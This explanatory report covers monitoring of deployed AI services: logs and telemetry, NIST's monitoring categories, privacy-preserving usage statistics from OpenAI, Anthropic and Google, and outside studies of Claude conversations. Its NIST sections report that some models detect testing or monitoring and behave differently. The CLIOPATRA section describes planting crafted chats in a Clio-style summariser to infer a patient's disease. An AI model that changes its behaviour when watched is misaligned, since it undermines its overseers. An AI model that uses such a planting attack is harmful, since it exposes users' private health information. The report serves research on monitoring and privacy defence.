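# Real-time measurement of AI services and access to the data

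## What there is to measure in a running AI service, and who can see it

An AI service is an AI model running for users or customers through an app or a programming interface. ChatGPT is an AI service, and so is the assistant on a bank's website that runs on a model the bank rents. The provider is the company that offers the service, and the host is the company whose computers run the model. The host is often a cloud company, and one company may be both provider and host. Infrastructure operators run the clouds, networks, data centres and power grids that the service depends on.

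Running software produces telemetry, which is measurements the system sends out automatically, such as response times and error counts. It also writes logs, which are time-stamped records of events, such as a request and its answer. A company can use this data to work out how many people use its service, roughly what they use it for, how often it fails and what resources it consumes. Specialists call measuring an AI system in real use after its release post-deployment monitoring.

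Companies already test their models before release, but mostly in controlled settings. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected when someone was testing them. Records from real use therefore matter, but the regulators, researchers, infrastructure operators and users who each need some part of them mostly cannot get it.

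### One request, from the app to the power supply

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot about the weather in Paris. The airline built the app, an AI laboratory made the model, and a cloud company hosts it.

The first record comes from the app, which can log each call it makes to a model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open-source telemetry standard OpenTelemetry, sets out what each entry should contain. The entry must give the type of operation and the provider's name, and it includes the model requested, any error and a conversation identifier where these exist. Developers should also add the exact model that replied, which can be a more specific version than the one requested, and the number of input and output tokens (the units of text, often parts of words, that models process and providers bill for). The text of the question and answer is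 left out unless the developer opts in, and OpenTelemetry warns that it probably contains personal data. The company that runs the app holds this record or pays a monitoring firm to hold it.

The host, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from several makers through a service called Bedrock. A full Bedrock log entry holds the time, the customer's account number, the region, the model, the caller's identity, the token counts and the text in both directions. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* includes a sample entry with 25 input tokens and 150 output tokens. The log is off by default. If the airline turns it on, AWS delivers it to storage in the airline's own account. The log omits calls made through certain other Bedrock entry points. AWS also supplies less detailed figures. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* lists the number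 of calls, the response time and the token counts, but no message text.

Companies whose models run on Amazon Bedrock cannot see the service's logs or customers' prompts. According to AWS's *Data protection*, this is because AWS copies each company's software into accounts that only AWS operates. AWS itself keeps some text for up to 30 days to detect abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists this text as all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and, for most OpenAI models, the traffic that an automatic classifier flags.

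When the maker of a model runs its own service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, one company has the conversation, the account and the token counts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS as it stood in May 2026. All four give customers a count of tokens for each request, with a separate count for the reasoning tokens that a model generates before it answers. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its developer platform for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for less; Google's standard period is 90 days. The region in such a record shows where the host admitted and routed a request, but not which machine did the computing.

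Below the host's software, chips report their own power draw and data centres have electricity meters. But a chip usually works on many requests at once, and the electricity company sees only the demand of the whole site. None of the four companies reports energy per request. Ansari puts that measurement in the lowest of four grades of readiness and token counting in the highest, and attributes the gap to a product decision rather than to missing equipment. He cautions that the high grades assume the company cooperates. A token count shows a regulator what the host chose to record, and checking the count when a host has something to hide takes further technology, much of it unfinished.

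*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that nobody in this chain has a complete picture. The airline knows what its chatbot is for but not how loaded the host's machines are. The laboratory could fix a fault in the model but may never see the answer that revealed it. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) also considers people who are affected by someone else's use of an AI system but don't use or run any part of it themselves. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter's AI tool may have the best evidence of a fault without knowing that AI was involved.

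### NIST's inventory

The NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, gives the broadest list of what one might measure. It divides monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column gives one difficulty the report records for each.

| Category | Question | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to check against come late, cost a lot or do not exist |
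| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Pop-up surveys draw replies mainly from unhappy users |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and directives? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
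| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one case |

Rao and colleagues drafted a first version of these categories from 23 papers, partly by asking three language models to sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Those figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250. The reading list grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, and all are anonymous. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but weaker evidence on what companies record, since NIST did not inspect anyone's systems.

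Its most useful findings here concern information sharing. A laboratory often does not know how people use its model unless the company that deploys it monitors use and reports back. The law restricts companies that want to share this information, because logs can contain personal data that they may not disclose without consent. Contracts that promise business customers confidentiality also restrict them. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents. Some did not know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and no central body collects such reports. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on press coverage. Employers cannot see all of their staff's use of AI services, since some of it goes through personal accounts.

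Access alone would not fix all of this. Participants also thought that the field makes too little of the telemetry it already has.

### What governments could ask for

NIST's report deliberately leaves out adoption, meaning which industries use AI, how much they use it, and how that affects the economy. Before ChatGPT was released, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure such things. It defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to show changes. Its model was product testing, such as NIST's 2019 test of more than a hundred face recognition systems on standard sets of pictures, which found that accuracy differed between demographic groups. The paper suggested that governments could run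 such tests continuously and on other kinds of AI.

They did not ask for the companies' own data. A footnote limits governments to what "a standard customer could expect to get". They also predicted that the information gap between governments and companies would widen without such a programme.

Three years later, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) went further in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*. They argue that governments should obtain data from inside the industry, by agreement or by law. They sort this data into three kinds.

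*Model integration and usage information* covers which apps use which models, and in which industries and places. Hosts usually have it. Governments could ask for the total volume of requests, the volume by industry code or region, and the minutes of downtime per month. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors the uptime of payment firms such as Visa.

*Application usage information* describes what people do with an app, and the app's developer usually has it. It includes the purpose of a request (such as screening CVs or therapy), how much the model uses tools such as a web browser, and anonymised chat logs from users who consent. People who know they are sharing their chats may not be typical users, so the logs may be a skewed sample.

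*Impact and incident information* covers harm, near misses and wider social effects. Companies can supply counts of declined requests and closed accounts, but Stein and colleagues trust outside observation more for this kind of information.

Much of the value comes from combining the three. One rejected applicant's complaint of bias looks like an isolated case. But if usage data show that a few AI systems screen CVs for a large number of employers, the same bias may be excluding the same people across those employers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still organises post-deployment monitoring under these three headings, and large providers now voluntarily publish a few of the figures in their usage statistics.

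Asking hosts doesn't capture all use, though, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and run it privately. No company has a count of what these users do.

### How fast is "real-time"?

Reporting delay is the time between an event and when a given party can see a measurement of it. People who want short delays tend to ask for "real-time" data, which is not a fixed standard. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, requires them to give users "continuous and real-time access" to their data but does not define the phrase.

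Carey-Wilson, Dusseault and Riley (2026), in *Defining 'Real-Time'*, tried to fill the gap by examining 18 existing data feeds in health, finance and messaging. They distinguish absolute real-time, the instant at which an event occurs, from functional real-time, the point beyond which more speed makes no difference to the person using the data. No system can reach the former. The latter varies enormously:

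- For a chat message it is about 100 milliseconds, because people perceive anything quicker as instant.
- For a heart-rate monitor it is about 8 seconds, since a stable reading has to average over a full breath.
- For a glucose sensor it is 5 minutes, which is how long sugar takes to pass from the blood into the fluid that the sensor measures.

They also sort feeds by frequency into live, near-live (every minute or every few minutes) and periodic (in batches after a fixed delay). The delays they quote for particular products are best-case estimates, some from developers' forums, so it is safer to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

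Delays in sharing data are often deliberate. The maker of the Dexcom G7 glucose monitor updates its own app about every 5 minutes but withholds the data from outside developers for an hour in the United States and three hours elsewhere. Carey-Wilson and colleagues accept that delays can serve security or better analysis, but suggest that a regulator might scrutinize this one because the company does not apply it to itself.

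None of the 18 feeds comes from an AI service, but the same two questions apply to AI services: what decision does a measurement inform, and how long can that decision wait?

A provider needs error rates and response times within seconds, because its engineers can act on them. A slow decline in the quality of answers may take days to show up in any data, however quickly the data arrive. Infrastructure operators don't need to know what anybody asked. A cloud company needs to see load within seconds to move work between machines. A grid operator needs demand data just as quickly, and also needs forecasts years ahead for new power lines. Users want to know at once whether the service is down or the problem is on their end, and before they type anything, they need to know who will keep it. Regulators have the widest range of timing needs. They should hear of a dangerous malfunction within hours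 or days, while figures on which industries use AI are almost as useful if they arrive only once a quarter.

At present, regulators mostly get information that arrives slowly. The EU's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies file before a product reaches the market, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), and companies can generally meet their later duties with periodic updates. However, some laws now require them to keep logs and report serious incidents. A public service also produces other signals, such as complaints, press coverage and independent research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a model used only inside the company that built it produces none of these. How often to measure is also unsettled, and one participant in the NIST workshops asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

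### Why the data stay where they are

Stein and colleagues list four standing problems, and faster or finer data tend to make every one of them worse.

Commercial secrecy is the most obvious reason to restrict access to the data. A breakdown of usage by industry or region shows competitors where the market opportunities are, and this month's figures are more useful to them than last year's. Some disclosure might do good by encouraging competition. Complete confidentiality is also risky, because when a regulator keeps a company's safety data secret, commercial interests can conflict with public safety.

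Monitoring also requires money for storage, computing and staff, and participants told NIST that some organisations avoid it for that reason. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are especially expensive to monitor, and human reviewers add to the cost. If the industry pays for the monitoring, people may question whether it is independent. Stein and colleagues cite drug-safety studies funded by manufacturers as a warning about quality.

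Publishing the number of requests that a service declines can also help attackers, because it gives them some indication of how well the safeguards work. The same statistic can make a diligent company look worse than one that barely checks, because a company that looks harder finds more misuse. A duty to report therefore gives companies a reason to find less.

Privacy is the hardest of the four, because the most informative records are the conversations. Stein and Dunlop, who favour more monitoring, warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists privacy among the key challenges in tracking how people use AI, along with infrastructure for sharing what companies learn. Several techniques reduce the risk, but they protect against quite different things.

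### Publishing figures without exposing people

De-identified data are individual records from which someone has removed names and other direct identifiers. The remaining information can still be enough to identify a person. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user. Free text poses a greater risk because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in their conversations.

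Aggregate data avoid this by showing only counts or shares over many users. Publishers often withhold any count below a minimum, such as 20 people. This works tolerably well for a single table, but a series of updates can still single someone out. Suppose a provider publishes a running total of the people at one hospital who have asked about a certain drug, and the total rises from 20 at ten o'clock to 21 at eleven. Both figures satisfy the rule, but subtracting one from the other isolates one person, and a colleague who knows who came on shift at ten may be able to guess the name. More frequent publication makes more such subtractions possible.

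Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Publishers usually meet it by adding random noise. If two datasets differ only in whether they include a certain person, the probability of any result under one dataset may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the limit stricter. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an observer can learn only a limited amount from the result about whether that person was in the data, whatever else the observer knows.

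If each person adds at most one to a count, it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 at ε = 1. An error of one or two does not matter if 50,000 people used a feature yesterday.

If the provider publishes 24 hourly counts instead of one daily count, a person may appear in all 24, and the privacy losses add up. To keep the day's total at ε = 1, the provider can give each hour 1/24 of it. The scale of the noise then rises to 24 and its standard deviation to √2 × 24, or about 34. With 2,000 users an hour, that is an error of less than 2 per cent. With 40 users an hour, as there might be for a rare topic in a small country, the count is close to worthless. If the provider published a count every minute under the same daily total, the noise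 in each count would have a standard deviation of about 2,000.

The provider could instead keep the noise at 1.4 for every hour and let ε rise to 24 over the day. But e^24 is about 26 billion, and a limit that loose protects hardly anyone. Faster publication therefore reduces accuracy or privacy.

The amount of noise depends partly on the method. If the provider counts each person only in the first hour in which they appear, the noise falls back to 1.4, but the statistic changes from people active in that hour to people new that day. Better methods also exist for continual release, the repeated publication of figures from data that keep growing. Some coordinate the noise between releases, so that the errors partly cancel when a reader adds up the hours. Others accept a tiny, stated probability that the guarantee fails, which lets the noise grow with only the square root of the number of releases.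 For 24 hourly counts, the noise then grows by a factor of about 5, compared with 24 for the simple method, though from a somewhat higher starting point.

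## Usage statistics published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish statistics on what people do with their AI services. The statistics come from private conversations, which are too numerous and often too personal for employees to read. All three companies therefore use language models to sort the conversations, and they publish only shares, rankings and descriptions of large groups. The companies sort conversations differently and cover different products, so figures that sound alike can measure different things.

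Suppose a baker asks an AI service to write a letter to the landlord requesting another month to pay the bakery's rent. The service writes the letter, and the baker replies "make it friendlier". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each use their own method to turn this exchange into a statistic.

### From a conversation to a published figure

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's system, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works through a sample of conversations in six steps:

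1. A Claude model answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the baker's exchange might become "write a letter to a landlord about late rent".
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats until the groups settle.
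4. The system deletes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A Claude model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
6. A model checks each summary and removes the groups whose summaries still contain private information.

Private information here includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. The system then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

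Some questions have a fixed set of answers, such as whether a conversation concerns work, coursework or personal matters, and the system only needs to count the answers. Anthropic uses both kinds of question in its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025. The index also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks.

OpenAI classifies individual messages for its Signals series. For the first release, in February 2026, it drew 100,000 messages from each month and removed personal details from them. A language model then labelled each message using fixed prompts, with the earlier part of the conversation as context. It labelled whether the message was likely to be part of someone's work and whether the user was asking (seeking information or advice), doing (requesting a piece of output) or expressing (neither). It also assigned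 a topic and an O*NET work activity. The baker's "make it friendlier" would probably be labelled as work and doing, with writing as its topic. OpenAI leaves out users who say they are under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training.

OpenAI then adds random noise to meet differential privacy, with a limit that applies to each message rather than each person. One message can affect up to 21 of the published breakdowns, so OpenAI sets the noise for their combined effect, at ε = 2. Apart from a tiny stated chance of failure, one message can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. For someone who sent two messages that month, the formal limit loosens to e⁴, or about 55, and it loosens further with every message. But a sample of 100,000 messages from a service as large as ChatGPT will rarely contain more than one or two from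 the same person.

Google's series is the AI & Economy ATLAS. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) started with 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. Filters removed contact details, financial records, health information and similar data, and random identifiers replaced the ones in the logs. A classifier separated work interactions from the rest. Gemini models summarised each interaction, the system discarded the full text, and a clustering tool grouped the summaries. The system dropped any group with fewer than 10 users. Gemini models then matched each remaining group to one official category, either an O*NET task for work or an activity from the American Time Use Survey for everything else.

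| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals | Google ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Conversations | Single messages | Groups of similar interactions |
| Period of the latest data | April to early June 2026 | July 2024 to September 2026 | 6 to 19 April 2026 |
| Products left out | Claude reached through other companies' clouds | Enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex | Paid use of the programming interface, Workspace, Translate, AI Overviews and others |
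| Age of the newest data at release | About three weeks | Under four weeks | About three months |
| Updates | Every few months in early 2026, none from late June to mid-November | Quarterly, by OpenAI's stated plan | No schedule |

### What people use the services for

Anthropic's latest Economic Index report covers ordinary chats, the office-work agent Cowork, the coding tool Claude Code and direct use of the programming interface. In chats and Cowork, personal use rises from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. The most common outputs are explanations (17 per cent), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

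Anthropic also linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Only 12 per cent of the respondents were women, and roughly 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 per cent of US workers, so the survey is more representative of committed Claude users than of the workforce.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Writing and technical help make up a larger share of work messages than of other messages. *Usage Shifts to Broader Demographics*, an outside summary of data from early 2026, reports that people with typically feminine first names had come to send more than half of the messages for which OpenAI could infer a gender, and that usage had shifted toward users over 35. It also reports that Japan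 rose eight places to 35th in messages per person. Signals gives shares and ranks but no message counts, so a government could not use these files to find the total volume of requests by region, a measure Stein and colleagues proposed.

OpenAI took the method for Signals from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, and reused the paper's classifier prompts. The study sampled roughly 1.5 million consumer conversations, according to *OpenAI Signals* by the market research firm MFour. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) states that Signals turned the one-off study into a regular series that anyone may reuse under an open licence.

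In Google's data, work accounts for only 14 per cent of use in the Gemini app and AI Mode, the company's AI search product. Iscenko and colleagues still observed use in 68 per cent of detailed occupations, which cover 88 per cent of US employment. The median occupation with any observed task use had AI use in 21 per cent of its tasks. Outside work, questions about government services and civic obligations were almost twenty times as common as the time Americans spend on them would suggest. About a third of conversations were in English.

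Google's 14 per cent for work is well below Anthropic's share. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) classed 42 per cent of February 2026 conversations in Anthropic's consumer app as personal and 12 per cent as coursework, which leaves about 46 per cent for work. Differences between the products probably explain most of this gap. Google's AI Mode has over a billion monthly users who come to it from a search engine, whereas computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations in Anthropic's app. Google also has no separate category for coursework, so it counts a student's essay as non-work.

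For the 21 per cent figure, Google counted a task only if at least 25 people in its sample had used Gemini for it. In a larger sample, more tasks would reach that threshold, so the figure would rise even if nobody changed how they worked. The figure also reflects how many of an occupation's listed tasks appear in the data, not the share of a typical worker's tasks or time that involves AI.

Cumulative counting also affects comparisons between companies. Google found that about 30 per cent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. Anthropic reports 49 per cent, but it counts tasks seen in any of its samples so far, so its figure cannot fall. In Anthropic's first study the figure was 36 per cent, much closer to Google's.

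### How much of the work is automated

The companies seem to disagree most about automation. Anthropic's first study, in 2025, classed 43 per cent of Claude use as automation and 57 per cent as augmentation, in which the AI supports a person who stays involved. Google classed less than 10 per cent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work as attempts to automate a task from end to end.

Definitions account for part of the difference. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types. Directive conversations, where the user hands over a task ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, where the user returns with a correction ("make it more casual"), count as automation. Task iteration, validation and learning count as augmentation. The baker's exchange is a feedback loop, so it would count as automation. Google's scheme has separate categories for partial drafting and for review and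 refinement, and the same exchange would probably fall into one of those. OpenAI would call it "doing", a category that covers any request for output, however closely the user supervises the work. Only Google's scheme is meant to identify when AI replaces a whole task.

The two percentages also have different denominators. Google's figure leaves out routine tasks, which earlier technologies automated most readily, while Anthropic's covers all the conversations in its sample. The figures are also more than a year apart, and the main text of Anthropic's latest report gives no overall automation share to compare with Google's.

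Usage statistics can differ between products even when the same classifier produces them. Anthropic rates the autonomy that users give Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scores on average 0.37 points higher than chats and Cowork, or 0.26 points higher among conversations that run on the same class of model. About two thirds of the 0.37-point difference comes from people delegating more of the same kind of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has one human prompt.

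ATLAS leaves out many of the products where one would expect the most delegation, including agentic coding tools and business software. Google economist Scott Strand told Axios that using data from the business products "just wasn't even an option", and Axios reported that Google keeps no logs for them. Google's figure is therefore good evidence that people rarely hand whole tasks to its consumer products, but only weak evidence about automation inside companies. One would have to run both companies' classifiers on the same conversations to measure exactly how much of the gap in their figures comes from differences in products, definitions and classifiers. A first attempt could use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats.

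### How old the figures are

Anthropic now samples conversations every day and can study usage by the hour, whereas earlier reports relied on seven-day samples, but the public gets the results weeks or months later. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 January, used data from November 2025. Data from 5 to 12 February were published on 24 March, about six weeks later. The latest data run to early June. In mid-November, when those data were more than five months old, Anthropic's dashboard still gave 26 June as the date of its last update.

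Anthropic also publishes studies between updates. One from 5 November covered 207,049 sessions of research use, and data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

OpenAI has published faster and more regularly, releasing its September 2026 figures on 26 October. Google published 95 days after the end of its two-week sample and has not decided how often to repeat the study. Figures this old are still useful for labour-market research, but they cannot be used to detect a sudden change in how people use a service. The companies do not publish the more timely data needed for that.

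### How accurate the labels are

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew in advance. It put 94 per cent in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. This is a strong result for broad topics, but a model generated each chat from a given category, so the chats probably stay on topic more than real conversations do. The test also does not cover harder judgements, such as whether a user is delegating or collaborating.

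Google also used artificial data, and it compared its classifiers with human raters. Iscenko and colleagues report that the classifiers did at least as well as human experts, but warn that findings on narrow occupations are less certain than those on broad groups. Even perfect classification would not always identify who is typing. A baker's letter, for example, may be counted under a task that O*NET assigns to office clerks, and wage comparisons would then use the clerk's wage.

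Sampling error is small for large groups. A share near 50 per cent in a random sample of 100,000 messages has a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points. For a small US state with 400 messages in the sample, the standard error is 2.5 points, before OpenAI adds any noise. OpenAI warns that its state figures vary more for this reason.

A larger sample does not correct errors caused by a badly worded question. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will give an answer about every conversation if the question demands one. If asked for a user's attitude to running, it might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations prefers to sit still. If asked to name a problem in each conversation, it will find problems in ordinary ones. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". It adds that group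 descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues, partly because its own prompt slightly favours groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Clio's figures on misuse therefore need more caution than its figures on harmless topics such as recipes.

### Whether private facts can leak out

Clio's privacy protection depends largely on models following instructions. Tamkin and colleagues checked it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They described this as an empirical result, because it is hard to formally guarantee privacy in a system that writes free text.

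Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on such a system in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real chats from WildChat and 100 invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, could plant specially written chats in the sample, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries.

With Claude models running the copy, the best attack identified the right disease in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for an educated guess without the summaries. A more cautious version, which answered only when a summary seemed to reveal the disease, answered in 17 per cent of cases and was always right. With the open-weight Qwen models, it answered in 65 per cent of cases and was almost always right. Larger samples gave more protection, but even among 100,000 chats, the cautious attack worked on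 2 per cent of the patients when five symptoms were known and Claude models ran the copy.

The first privacy step often failed before any attack began. Claude Haiku 3, the small model that wrote the individual summaries, left the disease in 49 per cent of them and the gender in 53 per cent. Most of the experiments skipped Clio's final privacy check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately and found that it missed serious leaks.

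The experiment did not use Anthropic's live system, and it removed an obstacle that a real attacker would face, since the random sample might not include the target's conversation. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a hundred, an attacker interested in one particular chat would fail 99 times in 100, however many chats the attacker planted.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it. In its later threat model, which sets out the attacks it guards against, Anthropic describes planting conversations as possible but far too difficult for the reward. One reason it gives is that it publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards. This argument is weaker for the Economic Index because daily sampling now means an attacker would not need to guess the period. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a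 study's design in advance.

Anthropic commissioned an outside audit in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the groups published in three studies. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result. The audit is reassuring about ordinary releases, but it did not test planted conversations and so does not address the finding of Annamalai and colleagues.

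*Urania* (Liu, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system built at Google Research that does have a formal privacy guarantee. The system groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining group, and a language model assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A language model then writes the group's summary from those keywords alone.

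The total ε is the sum of the values for grouping, sizes and keywords. The guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions. It also holds if someone plants chats, because the limit on what one conversation can reveal applies whatever the other conversations contain. However, this protection makes the summaries less detailed. With a list of about 200 keywords, a summary can easily miss a new or unusual use, and finding unanticipated uses was one of Clio's main purposes.

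*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study, has since applied Urania to real requests for images. It also summarises the earlier tests, in which Urania leaked less information than the alternatives and evaluators preferred some of its summaries to those of a system without formal privacy guarantees. That comparison used a simplified imitation of Clio, because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. Iscenko and colleagues list four privacy protections for ATLAS, but differential privacy is not among them, so Google had not yet adopted its own stronger method for its main economic series.

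### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI (2026) argues in *OpenAI Signals* that governments, employers and teachers are making decisions about AI based on little more than anecdotes, and that regular figures give them a common reference point. Anthropic makes a similar case on its *Economics* page. The argument is persuasive, because without these publications the public would know far less about how people use AI. The companies publish them despite having commercial reasons for secrecy.

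The companies decide what to ask, how to categorise the answers and when to release them, and they have an interest in the conclusions. Iscenko and colleagues write that their data do not support claims of imminent mass automation of white-collar work. They acknowledge that some products are missing, but a sample without most business use would be unlikely to show such automation even if it were under way. OpenAI's division of messages into asking, doing and expressing cannot settle the question either, and outsiders cannot relabel the messages because they cannot see them. All three series deal almost entirely with use and contain very little on incidents or harm, the kind of information for which Stein and colleagues trusted companies least.

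Publishing the method answers part of the objection. OpenAI has released its classifier prompts, so anyone can test them on public chats and see where they go wrong. But nobody outside the company can check how it drew the sample or what the logs left out. In 2026 Anthropic went further and let three outside research groups write their own questions about Claude conversations, although it still drew the samples, ran the system and reviewed the results before sharing them.

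## Outside researchers' studies of Claude conversations

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams ask their own questions about private conversations with Claude. The teams came from Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May, but the researchers read none of them. Anthropic Insights, the system formerly called Clio, answered the questions about each conversation and returned only totals and descriptions of groups.

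Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The claim depends on the studies being independent, because academics had already worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT data. Chatterji and colleagues did so in 2025, and MIT Media Lab's *Affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a joint project that combined an analysis of real ChatGPT use with user surveys. Anthropic, by contrast, left the conclusions to the three teams.

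### From proposal to published data

Anthropic started in February 2026. According to its appendix, it chose teams with expertise that it lacked, and all three were groups it already had a relationship with. It wrote them a guide to what the tool could do and signed an agreement with each. The teams chose the research questions and designed the studies, and Anthropic could review the work on only four grounds:

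- the privacy of users
- information that could help people violate its usage policies
- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research

The agreements leave the teams free to publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic.

Each team then submitted a proposal with the exact questions it wanted Claude to answer about every conversation. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording and checked for legal risk, but say they did not steer the teams towards flattering results. A trial run on WildChat, the public collection of chats, then let the teams compare Claude's answers with the conversations themselves. The teams could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed them and Anthropic ran them on Claude data.

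Anthropic's staff read every group description before passing the results on. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and write a first account. Anthropic checked these accounts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to descriptions of how its tool works. In August it published the aggregate data from all three studies.

| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people and AI work together | How people feel while using Claude | Time saved by coding agents |
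| Source of conversations | Claude chats | Claude chats | Claude Code |
| Groups altered or removed | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus one whole question | 1.8% |
| Conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
| Write-up in early December 2026 | Finished in November | Unfinished | Unfinished |

Anthropic altered or removed groups that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the teams why in each case. It left in most of the groups that described the misuse itself. It also removed one question from the Oxford study entirely, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. The Oxford percentages do not count that question, so the statement that the changes affected less than 5 per cent of each study understates how much Oxford lost.

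The work was slow, with six months between the first agreements and the August release, and Stanford's finished paper came out half a year after the last conversation in its sample. Anthropic describes the pilot as resource intensive but gives no figure for money or staff hours. It paid for all the runs on Claude data, though computing was probably a small part of the cost. At the rate Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024, one run on 250,000 conversations would cost about $120. Even several times that amount is little compared with the wages of people who check the results by hand, given that the Stanford data alone contained 891 groups.

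### What Stanford found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 chats from 25 April to 9 May. They wanted to know how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude. A Claude model considered how hard each outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage a mistake could do, and then put the task in one of four tiers:

- *ephemeral*, such as personal notes (20 per cent)
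- *operational*, such as a presentation draft for colleagues (24 per cent)
- *consequential*, such as a client email that needs careful wording (44 per cent)
- *high-stakes*, such as a regulatory filing (12 per cent)

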